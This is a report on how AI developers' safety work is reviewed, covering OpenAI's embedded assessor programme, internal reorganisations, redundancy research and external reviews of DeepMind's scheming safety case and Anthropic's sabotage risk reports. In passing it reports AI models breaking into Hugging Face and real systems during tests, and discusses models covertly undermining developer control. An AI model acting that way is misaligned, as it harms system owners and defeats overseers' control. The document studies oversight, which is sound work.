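On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first organisations to take part. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the models' inner workings. OpenAI's descriptions give the scope of each project, as does Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

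| Organisation | What it is to examine | Arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, is to follow |
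| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

Goodfire's project is the least like an audit, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. The other projects are closer to audits. Apollo, for instance, is to test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit this behaviour, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

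If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. This lets findings reach the committee even if a manager would like to soften them. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance, and the terms Transluce published include no route to a regulator.

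OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security. Its protocol for the whole programme also provides for cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues intend such periods to stop assessors from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there, while Charnock and colleagues suggest them to stop assessors from taking trade secrets to a rival.

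The rules on conversations with staff matter most for internal dissent. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

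Attestation protects OpenAI against rumour, and a claim Apollo has verified itself is better evidence than a casual remark. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. OpenAI controls employees' access to the assessor, so it would presumably learn who had come forward. An engineer who distrusts the internal channels therefore cannot raise a doubt with the assessor in confidence.

OpenAI can ask to have confidential material removed from the reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. The terms have improved in one respect. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external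 testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated the contract's terms as confidential. Now Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement.

### The argument over access

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read staff messages on Slack. Von Arx said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. In an organisation like Thiokol, a doubt might well appear first in messages between engineers.

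OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thought both sides had a point, since OpenAI had chosen to invite credible assessors but the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

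Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about what the terms meant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of interpreting the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he described as an attempt to influence a decision during the talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access on offer was too little to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

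OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected" models, checkpoints and data for the first stage in its announcement. That wording let OpenAI choose what to share, but it referred to more than one model. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access might follow. If Meinke's description is right and no more access follows, Apollo could not say much about at least one of its four claims, that models have not tried to subvert control during internal use. Evidence for that claim has to come from outside training. The talks were still going on in early December.

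### What outsiders see, and who pays them

The dispute illustrates the main objection to this view, that outsiders see only what the company shows them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model's development contains a serious fault, and that the fault is equally likely to be in any of ten stages. An assessor who would certainly recognise it examines one stage, chosen at random, and finds nothing. The chance of a fault somewhere falls only to about 18%. If the assessor had examined nine stages and found nothing, it would have fallen to about 2%. If the company knew where the fault was and chose a different stage to show, the chance would still be 20%. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude from any of these reports that there was no serious fault.

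So it matters a great deal that assessors can publish what they asked for and what the company refused, as Transluce plans to do. Readers can then give a narrow report less weight, which they can't do with a summary that says only that independent experts reviewed the model.

Payment could also bias outside assessors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all of them, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Transluce is taking no money for its project beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work. A fee that doesn't depend on the results can still influence an assessor who hopes for another contract. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. An unpaid assessor may also want to be invited back. Transluce intends to return to OpenAI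 in early 2027 with broader access, though OpenAI has not yet agreed to the details. Apollo was evidently willing to risk its relationship by complaining in public, but a smaller organisation might not be.

Outsiders may also lack the power to act on what they find. A US slaughterhouse generally cannot sell meat across state lines unless a federal inspector has passed it. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, can publish their findings and take them to a board committee, but they can't stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Supporters of this view can answer that these are reasons to give outsiders legal powers. A regulator would still need people who understand the technology, and OpenAI argues that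 the US government doesn't have enough of them.

There is also evidence that internal channels do some good. In 2020 the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of more than a million reports that employees of listed American companies had made through internal hotlines and similar systems. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems for companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, even though more reports might be expected to mean more wrongdoing. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

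More reports may be a sign of openness, as on Edmondson's hospital wards, but a well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, so a badly run one could not count on the same benefit from installing a hotline. The reports were also mostly about things that had already happened, in matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, and few would have resembled an engineer's forecast about a cold O-ring. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply suppress what their own staff tell them. Outsiders also had a part, because in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress had required listed companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting.

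## Fifth view: safety belongs with the builders, and formal dissent has costs

People who hold the fifth view think the other remedies put too much distance between the person who finds a fault and the person who can fix it. The engineer who built a part usually knows its weak points better than any reviewer or outside assessor, and can sometimes repair it the same day. Managers who want to move quickly tend to like this view, and it draws on safety scholars' studies of how extra layers of protection fail. Its supporters want the builders to argue about risks while they are still designing the product, settle the argument and answer for the result.

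### Reviewers who know less and arrive late

A separate reviewer starts from documents that the builders wrote and needs time to learn the system. Before the reviewer has a firm opinion, the company may have finished the design and announced a launch date. A fault that would have taken a morning to fix during design may now require scrapping hardware, so managers have a strong reason to explain it away.

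OpenAI made a similar case in July 2026, when it put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the head of research, said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

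But a company can bring reviewers in at the first sketch and still have someone outside the project pay and promote them, much as NASA does with its technical authorities. Builders can also be too fond of their own work. Leon Ray, who worked for the customer, was more worried about the shuttle's joint than its builder, Thiokol, was. Rocketdyne likewise thought its engines much safer than Marshall's engineers or an independent consultant did. These are only two examples from one programme. Researchers could test the claim properly by giving builders and outsiders designs with known faults and counting how many each group finds and reports.

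### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to check models for catastrophic risks before release. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. The company moved him to another job in 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. At least two people had led the team before OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run it in February 2026.

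TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded its preparedness team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original claim and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. TNW noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

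In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. TNW objected in its original article that no single team now had the whole picture, but it published the article before OpenAI explained that all the leaders report to Jain. Someone still sees all the risks together, though under the July arrangement the safety teams report to Glaese, who also runs research.

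Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW, although mostly critical of the change, argued in its favour that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, partly because the people writing the assessments are not the ones who work most closely with the models.

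Marshall's treatment of Ray's memos shows that this can happen. But supporters of the second view would say the memos failed because nobody had to answer them. Moving the work into product teams would not require anyone to answer, and it could leave investigators unsure who should have acted.

In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, so the new arrangement did not prevent a slowdown. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and some of the testing behind it may date from before the change. A better test would compare how long warnings took to reach a decision, and how many changed anything, before and after July. Outsiders don't have the records to do this, though OpenAI may have them.

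### Do people take less care when someone else will check?

Another argument is that builders relax if they know a reviewer will look at their work. This draws heavily on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that posting more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could make the sites less secure.

A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats every layer of protection. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses aircraft engines as an example. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of stopping during a flight and a 0.01% chance of catching fire and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 1%. A second engine cuts it to about 0.03%, but with four it rises to 0.04%, because there are more engines to catch fire. Reviewers have a common-mode problem if they all rely on the same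 faulty test report.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take bigger risks. Shuttle managers did something like this when they tolerated damage to the primary O-ring partly because there was a backup.

The design researcher Don Norman applied the idea of shirking to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman suspected that a smaller group would have had a better chance of finding the fault. If 100 reviewers had checked independently, each with even a 5% chance of noticing the fault, all of them would have missed it only about once in 170 times. So they probably did not check independently,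 or few of them looked at the switches. But we cannot infer from one failure how many other faults the same reviewers caught.

The strength of the effect matters a great deal. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reworks Sagan's example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. It tries milder assumptions, in which each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they succeed or fail independently.

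| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% of current level | Each loses 5% of current level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, two guards are better than one. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right, and proposed collecting some from exercises with mock attackers. He also thought that having more guards could make them braver, since some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack they could not win. Similarly, an engineer who expects a reviewer's support may look harder for faults.

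Psychologists have since tested shirking in the laboratory. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone, and others thought they were half of a pair. First inspectors, who expected a partner to check the images after them, worked as hard as people on their own, and so did second inspectors who could not see their partner's marks. In another version, second inspectors who saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference from people working alone was not statistically significant.

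A reliable partner can make people less attentive. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) compared students who inspected circuit boards alone with students who inspected them after a robot had marked the defects. When the robot later missed five defects, the students working after it found 3.3 of them on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

If anyone checked less carefully in these experiments, it was the second checker. If engineers behave the same way, a company should worry less about careless builders than about reviewers who trust a good builder too much. It could reduce that danger by having reviewers reach their own conclusions before they read the builders'. But the participants had short tasks and no careers at stake, and they were looking for faults rather than designing anything, so the results are weak evidence about overcompensation. Cymek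 also cites studies in which two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time. Both cut back on checking, and in one study the pair together checked no more than one person did alone.

### False alarms and delay

Most parts are sound, so a company that encourages warnings will get many false alarms. In Cymek's first experiment, pairs found 71% of the targets and people working alone found 40%, but pairs also raised an average of 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6. Over the whole session, the second inspector added about 11 correct finds and 1.4 false alarms. That is a good result, but it depends on the images containing as many as 36 targets. If targets were a hundred times rarer and people raised false alarms at the same rate, the second inspector would add about 12 false alarms for every correct find.

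Every investigation takes time. In *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, a letter to Amazon shareholders, Jeff Bezos advised making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like, because waiting for 90% is usually too slow. Delay can also make a product less safe if a repair has to wait for the same approvals as a new feature.

Whether this is a good reason to discourage warnings depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. At 12 false alarms per real fault, investigating them all is worthwhile if missing the fault would do more than about 12 times as much harm as investigating a false alarm. That is easily true of a crewed launch but often not of an app. Managers can also reduce the delay, as the NRC did in its trials of faster non-concurrences. Companies can measure both the share of objections that prove correct and the time they take.

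### Objections written for the file

Formal checks can turn into paperwork. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, warns that a record of a completed check does not show that the second nurse checked independently. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but it cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that the practice reduces errors. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether nurses checked independently.

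Norman argued that the most dedicated workers will get around a safety rule that stops them doing their jobs, for example by propping a locked door open with a wastebasket. Other staff may use a safety rule to protect themselves. An engineer who files an objection before every launch can always say afterwards that they gave a warning, and managers will soon stop reading the objections.

The NRC has had no such flood of objections, perhaps because its forms made routine ones tedious to write. A company could also test whether its reviewers are really checking by putting a known fault into a design review and seeing whether anyone notices before signing. Some airport X-ray machines similarly insert fake images of weapons to keep screeners alert.

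Fear of lawsuits may be a more serious problem. In American civil cases, plaintiffs can usually demand relevant internal documents from the company they are suing, and an engineer's memo calling a part unsafe would help them a great deal. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell staff to raise concerns by phone instead of in writing. The second view relies on managers taking more care when they have to sign a rejection that investigators may later read. But that prospect also gives managers a reason to settle objections in conversation, so a duty to record them could lead to fewer written records than before.

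Keeping doubts off paper gives a company limited protection, because witnesses can still testify, as Thiokol's engineers did. A careful written answer to a doubt may even help the company show that it acted reasonably. Legislators can also protect some records. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, for example, generally keeps reports that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, though this may make it harder for injured people to prove negligence. It is hard to measure whether fear of lawsuits reduces written dissent, because spoken objections leave no record to count. Researchers could survey staff anonymously before and after a change in the law, and compare their answers with the number of written objections.

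### Disagree and commit

Managers who dislike formal objections still need a way to end arguments. Many use a rule called "disagree and commit", a phrase that Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems was using by 1991. People may oppose a decision until it is made, and then everybody helps to carry it out. Amazon's *Leadership Principles* require leaders to challenge decisions they disagree with, even when doing so is "uncomfortable or exhausting", and then to "commit wholly". Andy Jassy, now the chief executive, says on Amazon's website that the company expects people to speak up regardless of their level.

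This rule stops anyone from blocking a project simply by refusing to agree, and it stops a team that has lost an argument from doing the work half-heartedly to prove its point. Bezos gave the example of a programme that Amazon Studios wanted to make but that he doubted was worth making. He told the team that he disagreed and would commit, according to Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos says a 3-word phrase can help you make decisions quickly*. PYMNTS quotes him explaining that the decision would have taken much longer if the team had had to convince him.

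In that story, though, the boss deferred to the people who knew the subject best, whereas at Thiokol the engineers deferred to managers. The engineers' silence at the end of the final call is roughly how people behave when they have committed to a decision. The same rule can therefore lead people to follow either the experts or their superiors, depending on who makes the final decision.

In an earlier letter quoted by The Washington Post (2016), Bezos himself said that people should make consequential, irreversible decisions slowly and with a lot of consultation, and keep the fast process for those they can undo. A shuttle launch is irreversible. Releasing an AI model is less reversible than it can look, because withdrawing the model will not undo any harm it has already done.

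Amazon's principle does not cover what should happen to an objection after the decision. An engineer who raises it again may seem to be breaking the commitment, and a newcomer may never learn that anyone disagreed. A company could ask engineers to record their reasons and the evidence that would reopen the question, and then carry out the decision. If that evidence turned up, they could object again without breaking their commitment.

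## Do independent reviewers find more than dependent ones?

People who want independent review or outside oversight assume that a reviewer with nothing to gain from a project will report faults that a dependent one would miss or play down. People who trust the builders answer that such a reviewer knows too little to find much. Both could be right, because independence mainly affects whether a reviewer reports a fault, while finding it takes competence and access. The best experiment on this comes from pollution control, where the fault is fairly easy to find.

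### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor known for high readings could expect to lose customers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, picked at random, came under new rules, and the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, and every auditor earned the same fee from a central pool. Other technical staff later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with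 these back-checks.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with plants under the old rules.

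Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. They had the same training and instruments in both cases, so competence can't explain the difference.

The trial's results can't all be credited to independence either, because it changed five things at once. It introduced random assignment, central payment, back-checks, a bonus for accuracy, and a fee high enough to cover a proper audit, which was more than many plants had been paying. An auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has a reason to be honest even if the plant pays the bill. Testing each change separately against the old system would have required six groups of about 80 plants each, and might have missed smaller effects.

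The auditors also had an easier task than someone reviewing a new rocket or AI model. They knew what to measure, the law set the limit, and a second measurement could show who was right. The trial is therefore strong evidence that reviewers report more honestly when the company under review does not choose or pay them and somebody checks their work, but it is very little evidence that they find more. An AI company could use back-checks too, by having a second team rerun a random sample of its safety tests.

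### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's staff to check designs on its behalf. Under an older system, Boeing paid these employees, but the FAA appointed them and dealt with them directly. By the time of the MAX, Boeing also chose and managed them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the work of these roughly 1,500 employees.

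Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, the year before the 737 MAX entered service. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee listed "conflicted representation" among the main causes for concern in its report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The failure was in reporting, since these employees had the competence and access that outsiders usually lack.

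Independence from Boeing did not always help the FAA's own engineers find problems or get them fixed. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the design, and some of the FAA specialists who needed to know did not learn of the change. Even when FAA specialists had the facts, their managers did not always support them. The managers sided with Boeing when specialists wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables against debris from a burst engine.

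One aircraft is not enough to show that delegated review is worse in general. The committee's staff were looking for failures after a disaster, and no comparable airliner was certified by FAA staff alone. The FAA had also relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the employees Boeing picks, and the law forbids Boeing's managers to interfere with their work. Congress also ordered an expert panel to look at how companies like Boeing run the system. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings.

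In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the authorised employees to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, despite that person's finding that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Congress had banned such pressure about three years before the alleged incident. By the FAA's account, the authorised employee had reached the right conclusion and resisted.

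The FAA has also done more of the final checking itself. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In late September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for both, with the FAA and Boeing alternating weeks. If the agency assigned aircraft to weeks at random and had someone reinspect a sample from the FAA's weeks and a sample from Boeing's, it would have something close to the Gujarat trial.

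### Six outsiders and a Google DeepMind safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Between them, the six reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week for three months, or four person-months in all. They worked from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft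 near the end.

Many of the problems they found were missing definitions. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the document in deciding to deploy the model, or whether it was only a research exercise.

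DeepMind had also argued that a company's ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, and that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues challenged this premise with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing bad code. Knight's loss is well short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar definition of severe harm, and neither case involved deliberate sabotage, which was DeepMind's subject. But CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it, because one ordinary change got past the usual controls and did damage on a billion-dollar scale.

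The reviewers thought DeepMind had moderate support for saying that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

So outsiders with the right training and very little access can find substantial gaps in a safety argument. But most of the gaps these reviewers found were ones a careful reader could find on paper. They could not check whether DeepMind had run its tests properly, or whether it had internal documents that answered some of their questions. Nobody asked a group of DeepMind employees to do the same exercise, so we don't know whether they would have found less.

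Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Each reviewer should assess a question alone before discussing it with the group or reading the developer's view of it. Reviewers should ask what decision the safety case supports, exactly which system it covers, where people will use that system, and what would invalidate the case. A developer that has to keep some evidence confidential should say that the evidence exists, explain its part in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible.

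Time is a difficulty, because one round of comments took four person-months and AI companies are in a hurry to release new models. Closer contact with the developer would have saved some of that time. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their effort supplying information that was missing from the safety case, and they note that they could have sent it back early and asked for that information instead.

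### Staff and outsiders review the same report

Anthropic came closer to a direct comparison in 2025, when employees and outsiders reviewed the same document. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions leading to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". The internal reviewers, from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, had all the information the report's authors had, according to a talk on the project, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The outside reviewer, METR, had no financial relationship with Anthropic.

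METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review that ran from 20 August to late October. METR read the unredacted report and some internal material, and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One assumption concerned a training practice that can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could prompt these revisions without knowing more than Anthropic did, by asking for the evidence behind its answer.

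METR also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had managed to interview one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. This is weak evidence, because if one in five of the relevant staff had known of a discrepancy, a single interview would have missed it 80% of the time. Ten interviews would have missed it about 11% of the time. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance on the matter, which is as hard to interpret as the NRC's small number of dissents.

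Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had gone. Two of the three significant issues in the final version concerned how much Anthropic could conclude from its tests and from the model's apparent good behaviour. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage.

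Bowman and colleagues wrote that the two reviews led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers and supported changes to how the company trains its models. They largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. A recorded rejection would have to be more specific, listing each rejected concern and the reason for rejecting it.

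Both sets of reviewers doubted parts of the argument but agreed that the risk was low. Independence therefore made no difference to the verdict, perhaps because the verdict was correct. But METR had seen a draft of the internal review early on, so the two reviews were not separate attempts. Both also relied on information from Anthropic, and METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust. A company determined to mislead its reviewers could probably have done so. A non-disclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, though it made no changes.

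### The reviews of 2026

METR reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports in 2026. Its access varied considerably between reviews, and some of the reviews were more critical. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also had results from its own tests of the model, and it pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version.

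A second review that spring examined the risks of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that claim. METR reached the same conclusion in an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

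METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on the report's internal version, and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, but asked only for minor changes. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

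Better access may not explain that disagreement, because the two reviews covered different sections of the report, and METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about automated research in the spring, when it knew less. The August report also contains a review of one of its risk assessments by an extremely dependent reviewer, Anthropic's own model Claude.

An episode that summer is better evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases in which they had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August, while gathering material to send to METR, that the search had missed a set of records. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about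 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Staff found the missing records because they had to prepare evidence for METR, though a second internal search might have found them anyway.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", of the kind Altman promised at OpenAI. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Under the terms of the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any removals and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR had made a similar statement earlier that year in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

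Gyges (2026) disputes METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably disqualify it.

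METR's public criticism in May and November shows that these ties don't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic. They could still affect how strongly it states a finding or which questions it doesn't pursue, and readers would have no way to tell. But a stricter rule would exclude many qualified reviewers, because few people outside the AI companies know enough to do this work, and many of those who do have friends or former colleagues inside. If the remaining reviewers found half as many faults, the rule would be worthwhile only if the company were suppressing a lot of findings through friendship.

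### How to run a fair comparison

The Gujarat trial and the Boeing case suggest that independence matters most when reviewers already know the truth or can easily measure it. Reviewers of AI models often struggle to understand the system in the first place, and a well-informed employee may then be more useful than an outsider with a few documents. The AI reviews don't show how much independence or knowledge of the system matters, because none compared reviewers who differed in only one respect.

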